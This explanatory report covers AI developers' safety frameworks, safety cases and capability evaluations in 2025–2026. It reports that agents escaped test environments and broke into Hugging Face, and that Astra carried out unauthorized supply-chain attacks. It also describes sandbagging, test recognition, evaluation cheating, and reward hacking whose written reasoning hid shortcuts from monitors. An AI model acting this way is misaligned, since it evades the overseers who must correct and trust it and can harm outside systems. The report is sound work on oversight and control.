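OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It defines Critical as fully automated AI research, with two possible signs. The early sign is an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The late sign is that, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

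This is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. At five times Anthropic's example rate, a year would bring growth of 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or about 59,000-fold. A company that waited three months to confirm the late sign would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 15 months. The early sign is therefore more useful, provided testers can recognize a superhuman scientist.

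When a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI's framework says it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified them, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it says so publicly, and if its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

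### When Astra reached Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has this ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on recent tests and expert assessments. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

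Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. By then, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). One escape led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards for the tests, but the company was now relying on better containment for a more capable model.

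Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account of the delays and extra computing power involved. The company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. The company also said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which it "will evolve."

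The large run resumed on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had considered both misuse by people and unauthorized actions by Astra, and it cited tests in which Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor. It planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The announcement came 25 days after the first suspicion.

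The episode is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI reported the problem within a day and delayed work. But some of the slowdown had another cause. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which would have called for a response whatever level Astra had reached.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule as written. As of August 18, it had not made the update it had expected to make before any model reached Critical. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls, although the rule calls for a halt until the company has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that the new controls were that standard, and it described them in some detail. But it wrote them in response to the model they were supposed to govern, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

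### Leaving the answer until later

None of the three companies has published safeguards that it considers sufficient for fully automated AI research. Anthropic describes the argument a developer should be able to make and some measures the developer would probably need. Google may decide on safeguards when AI reaches that level. OpenAI has the clearest default, which is to stop development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a further level for superintelligence, though both expect automated research to make AI improve much faster.

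There is a practical case for leaving the rules for superintelligence open for now. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold safety margin between a model's current scale and the point where it might become dangerous. After a year, Anthropic reported that its testing methods could not predict such a margin with confidence and that teams had been rushing their tests to meet the deadline. It also concluded that a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided, one of the policy's triggers, did not call for the stronger safeguards at the level first proposed. A company that had fixed its rules for superintelligence in 2023 would probably have made more serious mistakes than these.

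Critics can also cite the same record. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and its next policy doubled the interval between tests to six months. Better tests may well have justified the longer interval, but a company that sets its own deadlines can easily find good reasons to extend them.

Version 3 raised the larger question of whether a company should promise to stop on its own. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change, says some readers will probably be upset that Anthropic has moved away from "binding ourselves to the mast." It notes that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This fairly corrects anyone who thought the old promise was unbreakable, but it also suggests that the promise was weaker than many people had understood.

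In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organization, cautiously sides with Anthropic. GovAI prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company would not keep. It values the new roadmaps and risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

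The concern about self-reporting also applies to decisions, because a "strong argument" is a demanding standard only if someone can reject a weak one. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Approval from the board and an independent trust is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. An outside firm checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge the outcomes. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group.

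How much this matters depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks very good to people who think its methods, applied with enough care and competence, can solve the problems of AI safety. If the problems are well beyond what those methods can solve, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

People debating these frameworks tend to confuse flexibility about which safeguards to use with flexibility about whether to proceed without adequate ones. A company can leave its choice of safeguards open and still promise not to proceed until they are adequate. Anthropic's old policy did this, and OpenAI's Critical rule still does. Uncertainty about future technology is a good reason to leave the choice of safeguards open, but not to drop the promise, because a developer that does not know how to make a model safe has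 more reason to wait. Anthropic's argument for dropping the promise is based on what competitors would do while it waited.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that AI developers would share. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but OpenAI has not said how a lab would pass it.

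## How the argument for safety changes as capability rises

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that a developer could use a safety case to show that it has followed its own safety framework. However, the frameworks mostly don't specify what the argument should be. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models become more capable.

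The paper illustrates the four kinds of argument with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby, is in jail, or does not steal. Someone who cannot judge any of this could still rely on the head of a good security firm who says the diamond is safe.

### What each argument has to show

To make an *inability argument*, a developer has to show that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so a red team lists the ways the AI, or people using it, could cause a catastrophe and designs safer "proxy tasks" that should be easier. An AI that fails the proxy tasks should also be unable to cause the catastrophe. Failure is good evidence only if the developer has tried hard to get the model to succeed, usually by training it on examples of people doing the tasks well. The model should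 also fail by a wide margin, because users may later find better tools or prompts.

The argument that an AI is safe because it is unable to do serious harm is the first to stop working. Clymer and colleagues expect it to fail before AI can do half of the cognitive work, measured by economic value, in one of the world's ten largest economies. An AI that useful could probably also do some of the dangerous things on the red team's list, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet.

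A *control argument* has the same structure, but the developer only has to show that the AI could not cause a catastrophe under its restrictions. The argument rests mainly on a control evaluation, along with evidence that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the restrictions. The red team has some advantages over the AI, since it knows how the safeguards work and can try again after a failure. Clymer and colleagues think these advantages may be enough for moderately capable systems, but perhaps not for AI whose work people can no longer reliably evaluate.

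In a *trustworthiness argument*, the developer accepts that the AI could cause a catastrophe and has to show that it would not. The developer needs evidence that the AI behaves well wherever people can reliably judge its behavior, and a reason to expect the same behavior in use. The second is harder to provide because the AI will meet situations that nobody tested. A developer can tolerate some rare failures if several AI systems check one another. The greater danger is that many systems fail together, which could happen if they were all behaving well only until they had a good opportunity to misbehave.

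Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this. The developer could show that the AI is not pretending to be aligned, although this works only while the tasks in use resemble the tasks in testing. Or the developer could examine the AI's inner workings to check that it believes its actions are harmless. The second method could in principle work at any level of capability, but in 2024 nobody had definitively located a belief inside a model.

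A *deference argument* requires AI advisers that judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers and give their honest opinion. A good record on questions that people can check is evidence of good judgment. To show that the advisers are honest, the developer needs a trustworthiness argument about them. Deference therefore has no capability limit of its own, but it requires the developer to have already shown that at least one AI can be trusted.

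### Multiplying the risks

A simple formula shows how the arguments fit together. It is an illustration, and nobody yet has reliable numbers to put into it.

Risk ≤ P(capable) × P(attempts harm, given capable) × P(safeguards fail, given an attempt)

The formula covers the risk that an AI causes a catastrophe on its own initiative during some period of use, so misuse by people needs a separate calculation. It gives an upper limit on that risk because an attempt that gets past the safeguards may still fail for other reasons.

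Inability arguments lower the first factor, trustworthiness arguments lower the second, and control arguments lower the third. Deference has no factor of its own because an AI adviser could help estimate any of the three. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, use a similar formula for scheming and warn that any figures from current methods would very likely be badly calibrated.

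Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model could cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 2% chance that the safeguards would fail if it tried. The risk is then at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in a thousand, which Clymer and colleagues use as their example of an acceptable threshold. The table shows what happens with a stronger model.

| Situation | Capable | Attempts harm, given capable | Safeguards fail, given an attempt | Risk at most |
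|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Certainly capable, safeguards as good as before | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Certainly capable, safeguards certain to fail | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The same, with the risk brought back to its original level | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

Losing the inability argument only doubles the risk in this example, because the developer already thought the model had a 50% chance of being capable. Losing control as well multiplies the risk by another 50. To bring the risk back to one in a thousand, the developer has to reduce the chance of an attempt from 10% to 0.1%. This assumes that safeguards always fail, which is extreme, but safeguards that stopped half of all attempts would help very little, because the chance of an attempt would still have to fall to 0.2%.

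The third factor also depends on what the developer does after catching an attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 49% chance of getting caught and a 50% chance of failing unnoticed. If the developer withdraws all its AI systems the first time it catches an attempt, a formula in *Safety Cases* gives a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or 2%, that one succeeds before any is caught. If the developer keeps the systems running and the AI tries 100 times, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but an AI might learn from its unnoticed failures. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest allowing it some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

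### Why the remaining factor is the hardest to measure

As the arguments from inability and control weaken, the case for safety comes to depend entirely on alignment. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about AI that might manipulate the people around it. Inability and control arguments both require the AI's abilities to be below some threshold, so safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems will have to rest on trustworthiness.

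Ordinary testing is not enough to support a figure as low as 0.1%. Suppose the stronger model will carry out a million tasks, each with the same small, independent chance of a harmful attempt. To keep the chance of any harmful attempt below 0.1%, the chance per task has to be below about one in a billion. A developer that sees no harmful attempts in n tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it would need about three billion tests without a harmful attempt. Even those results would be weak evidence if the model could tell that it was being tested.

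The developer therefore needs some other reason to believe that the model will not attempt harm. Balesni and colleagues consider two ways to find one. Evaluators could put the model in many different situations that would tempt it to reveal bad goals, while monitoring it for signs that it is only pretending to be good. Or researchers could learn which features of training produce scheming, so that developers can avoid them. They thought neither could be the main basis of a safety case in 2024, because there was little agreement on how to make a strong alignment argument or on whether anyone could make one at all.

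A model might be trustworthy even if its developer cannot prove it, but that would not help the developer decide whether to deploy the model.

More recent work supports treating an AI's motives separately from its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a harmful propensity, alongside capability, as a condition for losing control of AI, and reports that experts disagree about how likely this is. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, which correspond roughly to the three factors above. Its evaluations measure 13 aspects of these. Across 13 frontier models, the risk varied in ways that capability alone could not explain. This is a good reason to measure motives, but scores on such evaluations rank models against one another and do not give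 the probability that a model will attempt to cause a catastrophe.

### Sketches for models that could do serious harm

In 2024 Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, hypothetical examples for models at ASL-4, a safety level it had not yet defined. Such a model might be able to cause a catastrophe and might also sabotage the tests and monitoring meant to reveal this. None of the sketches relies mainly on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe.

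The first sketch uses interpretability. Researchers would look inside the model for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas, and watch for ones associated with deception or harmful plans. They would check the method on models that a red team had deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic could not show that such features cleanly separate harmful thoughts from harmless ones, or that the deliberately trained models resemble a model that has gone wrong by itself. Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher at Apollo Research, asked how anyone would find the most worrying features. Automated methods for working out what a feature means need examples of it being active. But under the sketch, Anthropic would withdraw a model if these features became active more than a handful of times in use, so normal work would provide hardly any examples.

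The second sketch is a control argument. The developer would restrict where the model works, have weaker but trusted models watch it, and test it in simulations that appear to give it a chance to do serious harm. The unsupported assumption is that the model cannot tell these simulations from real use. Anthropic calls this an open problem.

The third sketch concerns incentives. During training, the model would reason in a private space that is not scored, and researchers would compare the scores of answers that followed deceptive reasoning with the scores of other answers. If deception does not earn higher scores, training is less likely to have encouraged it. However, the private reasoning may not include everything that influences the model, and a pattern that holds in training may not hold in use. The argument also depends on the model not having been deceptive before this stage of training.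 Anthropic concedes that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

Balesni and colleagues' sketch, from the same year, has similar gaps. A control argument depends on showing that the red team is better than the AI at getting around safeguards, but they know of no reliable way to show this. The red team must also want to find flaws, even though each one may delay a product its employer wants to sell. They suggest paying the team more for finding serious flaws, or hiring people with no shares in the company. The safeguards have to stay effective for as long as the model is in use, but human reviewers become less alert after months without incident. Above all, the developer has to know that the model is not sandbagging, and there was no agreement on how to prevent sandbagging.

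*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses the second factor directly, using training in which AI systems argue against each other. Its argument depends on the model not holding back during training and on research that nobody has yet done.

### Writing a case for a real model

In October 2025 Anthropic published the first complete argument of this kind about a model in use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines whether sabotage by Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a later catastrophe, and finds the risk very low but not completely negligible. An internal team and METR (2025), an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Both agreed with its conclusion but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

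The company had expected to build the case on three largely independent arguments, one each for capability, alignment and control. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains why this did not work. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues could still describe AI systems as seemingly "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes. Twenty months later, Bowman said that unmonitored models could "do a lot of quite scary things," so the capability argument was already doubtful. The alignment argument was almost good enough. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out a rare case in which something in the context made a model act out of character. No leading company had all the monitoring and response systems that a convincing control argument would need.

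Anthropic instead identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety research or stealing its own weights. It then defended a few dozen smaller claims and showed how together they implied that each pathway was unlikely. The work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people, mostly to find out who would notice if a model did something strange and how quickly they would respond. In the process, Anthropic learned that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered for two or three of the nine pathways.

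This patchwork fits current models better than three pillars do, but it is harder to quantify. The product of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 is trustworthy only if sound evidence supports each figure. If the same tests support both the claim that a model is aligned and the claim that monitoring would catch it, a flaw in those tests makes both figures wrong. Anthropic avoided the term "safety case" partly because, in other industries, it suggests a level of rigor that AI safety has not reached.

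By February 2026, inability had taken on a different role, supporting the argument that a model is aligned. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 rests on what the company would expect given its earlier models and training methods, on an assessment of the model's alignment, and on the model's inability to undermine that assessment. One reason given for this inability is that the model was not reliable enough on complex tasks. The alignment evidence will therefore become weaker as models become more reliable, even if their goals don't change.

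METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model would not have it. Waiting for incidents is also a poor way to learn about a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

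In May, METR published a more critical review of a different argument, Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this claim. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low," according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models also now did so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests could no longer show what the models were unable to do.

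### Whether safety cases can bear the weight

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965. In safety-critical industries, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a case begins with a system's design and continues until its retirement. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument. AI safety cases mostly come at the end, when the developer argues that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests have found nothing wrong. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

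Feakins and colleagues want developers to list hazards first, then record what they did at every stage, including the choice of training data, to remove or reduce each one. Somebody must then take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. Under the British principle they recommend, a company must reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

Feakins and colleagues also answer a criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI control researcher who thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so the criticism applies to the AI version of safety cases and not to the method. This is a fair defense of the method, but starting the safety case earlier does not remove the temptation to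 argue for a product the company wants to release.

To counter that temptation, Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, in effect putting the AI on trial. They took the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave, who proposed risk cases after investigating the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Hostile review may still be useful for AI. METR's May review was a critique of this kind, and it found a gap that Anthropic's own report had not closed.

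The engineering approach helps less with the factor that matters most for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues cite, as an example of risk reduction, a training method studied by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and they suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. Those figures describe behavior in tests, and even if they were probabilities of a catastrophic attempt, 1% would be ten times too high for the stronger model in the example above. The principle of proportionate cost also becomes hard to apply when the possible harm is human extinction, because almost no precaution would be grossly disproportionate to that harm.

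Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have usually kept safety cases separate from security cases, which assume that somebody is trying to defeat the protections. A scheming model would belong in both kinds of case. Unlike an engine in a bird-strike test, a model may recognize that it is being tested and respond differently.

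## How a model's level is measured and where current models stand

Before a developer can choose a safety argument, it has to decide which capability level its model has reached. No single test is enough to determine this, so developers combine test scores with estimates of how much better the model would do with help, leave a margin for progress between tests, and ask experts to judge the result. By 2026 developers relied more on expert judgment because models were scoring near the top of many of the tests they had used.

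### From test scores to a level

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, such as a major cyberattack, and design "early warning evaluations" for the abilities this would take. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, staff run a quicker check that includes general benchmark scores. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case that its risk was acceptable.

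Testing the bare model would understate what people can do with it, so Google's testers use *elicitation*. They give the model extra computing power while it works and add scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools and helps it work through a long task. Google reasons that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than Google puts into testing for it, so its tests should err on the side of caution. It makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up that work. For this ability, Google can also look at whether its own research is going faster.

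A model's measured level depends a good deal on how much help it gets during testing. In mid-2026 UK AISI reported that standard evaluations limit how much computing power an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes both how capable the agent appears and how fast the frontier seems to move. Two developers with the same threshold but different computing budgets could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of it. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which covered the risk of sabotage, Anthropic cautioned that it lacked "high confidence in our elicitation" of the relevant abilities.

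Google compares the results with its alert threshold, which is set just below the critical level. When a model reaches the threshold, Google's staff, with outside experts if necessary, judge how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. They will usually apply safeguards, but if they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, they may adjust the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when the original threshold was a poor guess, but it also gives a company in a hurry an easy way to avoid acting on an alert. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis."

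### How a safety margin can vanish between tests

Suppose a developer measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish alone, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The developer sets the critical level at 40 hours and the alert threshold at 20, and tests its best model every six months. Ability has been doubling every eight months, so a model at the alert threshold should be eight months from the critical level. The six-month interval appears to leave two months to spare.

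The newest model scores 19 hours, just below the alert threshold, so the developer does nothing. The table shows what happens next at different rates of progress.

| Ability doubles every | Task length at the next test, six months later | Time until the critical level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 32 hours | 8.6 months |
| 4 months | 54 hours | 4.3 months |
| 3 months | 76 hours | 3.2 months |

If progress speeds up to a doubling every four months, the developer's best model crosses the critical level after 4.3 months, but the developer doesn't find out until six months. For about seven weeks, it runs a model above the critical level with safeguards meant for one below it. The developer gets no warning from the alert threshold, because ability passes both thresholds between two tests.

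The margin is wide enough only if

2^(time between tests ÷ doubling time) < critical level ÷ alert threshold

In the example, the right-hand side is 2, so the time between tests must be shorter than the doubling time. After the speed-up, the developer would need to test more often than every four months, or keep testing every six months and lower the alert threshold to about 14 hours.

Measurement error also reduces this margin. If poor elicitation missed a quarter of the model's ability, the model that scored 19 hours could manage about 25. With ability doubling every four months, it would reach the critical level in 2.6 months.

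These numbers are invented, but progress on real tests has sped up in a similar way. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems. It found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unsupervised was doubling roughly every eight months, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (2025). By May 2026, UK AISI reported a doubling every few months on its narrow set of cyber tasks, with recent models exceeding the earlier trends. Progress on these tasks may not match progress in areas such as research, but a developer that had based its margin on the December figure would have needed to revise it within half a year.

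Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" has become too small. But a change in trend is hard to notice in time, because it usually becomes clear only after results from several new models confirm it.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when a model passes nearly everything on it. A saturated test can't show whether the model is slightly or far above the test's range.

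This had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy by February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members to decide that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. People who work with a model every day know things that benchmarks miss, such as how often it gets stuck and how bad its mistakes are. But 16 colleagues are a small group with similar experience, and their employer wants to use the model. Outsiders also have no practical way to repeat the survey.

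Another method is to compare a new model with a stronger one. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model was below the threshold for automated research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is a sensible way to save work, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5's level, its rating of Sonnet 5 could be wrong too. Comparing abilities also reveals little about behavior. Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Sonnet 5 very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

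Sometimes the developer reaches no conclusion. In one of Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of the model without the usual refusals ran a simulated influence campaign and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both criticisms are fair, and they show why an if-then commitment needs a rule for inconclusive results. If a developer treats "inconclusive" as "below the threshold," poor tests make it easier to stay below. By contrast, OpenAI tightened its safeguards for Astra while it was still in doubt.

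### Uneven abilities and shortcuts

Thresholds often describe whole jobs, but tests usually measure only parts of them. A model may be far better than people at one part of a job and worse at another, so a test of one part may not show whether the model has reached the threshold.

A research project might take ten weeks, five for writing code and five for choosing experiments and checking results. An AI that writes code ten times as fast as a person would cut the project to five and a half weeks, less than a twofold speedup. If a later model were also ten times as fast at choosing and checking, the project would take one week. A developer that tracked only the speed of whole projects would see modest gains and then a sudden jump, while one that tracked only coding tests would think research was nearly automated when half of the job still needed people. Tracking both is safer, as is paying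 particular attention to the work that models still do badly.

Models also take shortcuts that make their scores hard to interpret. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the right answer by cheating may not have the ability the test was meant to measure. But if testers count every such attempt as a failure, they may underestimate a model that could have solved the task properly. So testers have to read the records of what the model did, which takes much longer than adding up scores.

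### Models that recognize tests or hold back

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. The rate was much higher in the scenarios that matter most for control, including resistance to shutdown and highly autonomous tasks.

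The rise in those scenarios is more worrying than the average. Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of cases when it believes a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 29% of the time, testers will see bad behavior in 0.71% of cases, which is a tolerable underestimate. But if it suspects a test in 90% of shutdown scenarios, testers will see bad behavior in 0.1% of them, a tenth of the true rate.

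The 29% figure does not measure whether Mythos Preview behaved differently when it suspected a test, and it may omit cases in which the model recognized a test without giving any sign researchers could detect. The institute concludes that testing before release cannot be the main basis for control. It prefers staged releases, live monitoring, incident plans and repeated authorization, which would all help with models whose early failures are small enough to recover from.

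Making tests more realistic also helps but is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Although the researchers had taken some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

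Sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately performs below its ability, distorts measurements of that ability. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that UK AISI's trends report found models could sometimes do this when prompted to. That finding is little evidence of whether they would do so unprompted. Unprompted sandbagging would be harder to handle than a saturated test. A developer can see that a saturated test has stopped working, but a sandbagging model's failure looks ordinary, so the developer may take it as proof that the model is below the threshold. A model that helps a red team could hold back in the same way.

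In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team prepares models that underperform on purpose and another tries to identify them. In *Loss of Oversight*, a LessWrong post about UK AISI's later work, Taylor (2026) mentions that the institute's most difficult sandbagging models were among those unaware of their own hidden trait. Such models are usually much harder to catch than models that know what they are concealing. This is a problem for any method that relies on questioning the model or reading its reasoning, since a model cannot reveal what it does not know about itself.

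### Autonomy and research ability in late 2026

Models could already do much more on their own than answer questions and write short pieces of code. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring, it was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step cyberattack simulations. Several times during 2026, models undergoing security tests entered the systems of real organizations. These incidents are evidence that models could carry out long tasks in unfamiliar surroundings and that instructions did not reliably keep them within bounds.

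Evidence is mixed on whether newer models stay within bounds more reliably. OpenAI had cited tests in which Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor. But in September, UK AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be true, because a model may obey explicit restrictions more often and still go too far where none were given. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than another recent Claude model on overall misaligned behavior. Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon were more encouraging. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

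Developers judged that their models had not reached their main thresholds for automating research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is starting to automate some components while people remain involved. The ten-week example shows the same uneven pattern. It remains unclear how quickly research would speed up if models mastered the remaining parts.

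Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its August risk report. The company rated the overall risk from automated research as low and said that its models did not meet the threshold for extra safeguards, according to a news report on the trading platform Webull. It was less confident than in earlier reports, and it had also seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. The report covered models up to July 15, including the most capable one, which was then in use only inside the company. By December that cutoff was almost five months old, which is a long time if some abilities double every few months.

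### Reasoning that models leave unwritten

Current models still do much of their difficult reasoning in text. The UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, lists this as one of the properties that make existing oversight work. It describes architectures that let a model reason entirely in hidden internal states as a possible future development, and experts disagree about whether they will become dominant. This suggests that the shift to latent reasoning that defines ACL-4 on Korbak's ladder had not happened by then.

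The written reasoning can become less useful well before that. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra performs better than earlier models and is also better at avoiding monitoring. In October, Dragan and Popa described how Google had accidentally made a model's reasoning less informative.

The accident concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google penalized shortcuts during a training run but mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google later analyzed the run to see the penalty's effect.

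Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

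As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start of training, and its reasoning included 888 of them and omitted 112. If the 26% increase means that it took 1,260 in a similar period at the end, its reasoning included about 801 and omitted about 459, roughly four times as many as at the start. A monitor that relied entirely on the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end, even if it interpreted the reasoning perfectly.

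Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change, and Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But this was one small run about shortcuts, and the figures might be quite different for sabotage or for a larger model.

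This required no scheming, which is the most important point for the control roadmaps. Nothing in Google's account suggests that the model had a hidden goal or was trying to mislead anyone. Training rewarded reasoning that did not mention shortcuts. A developer could therefore weaken its main evidence about a model without making the model more capable, and could mistake the result for better behavior. On DeepMind's scale, the model might then need the safeguards of a higher detection tier. A developer that tests only for new abilities could miss this, so it also needs to record what its training has rewarded.

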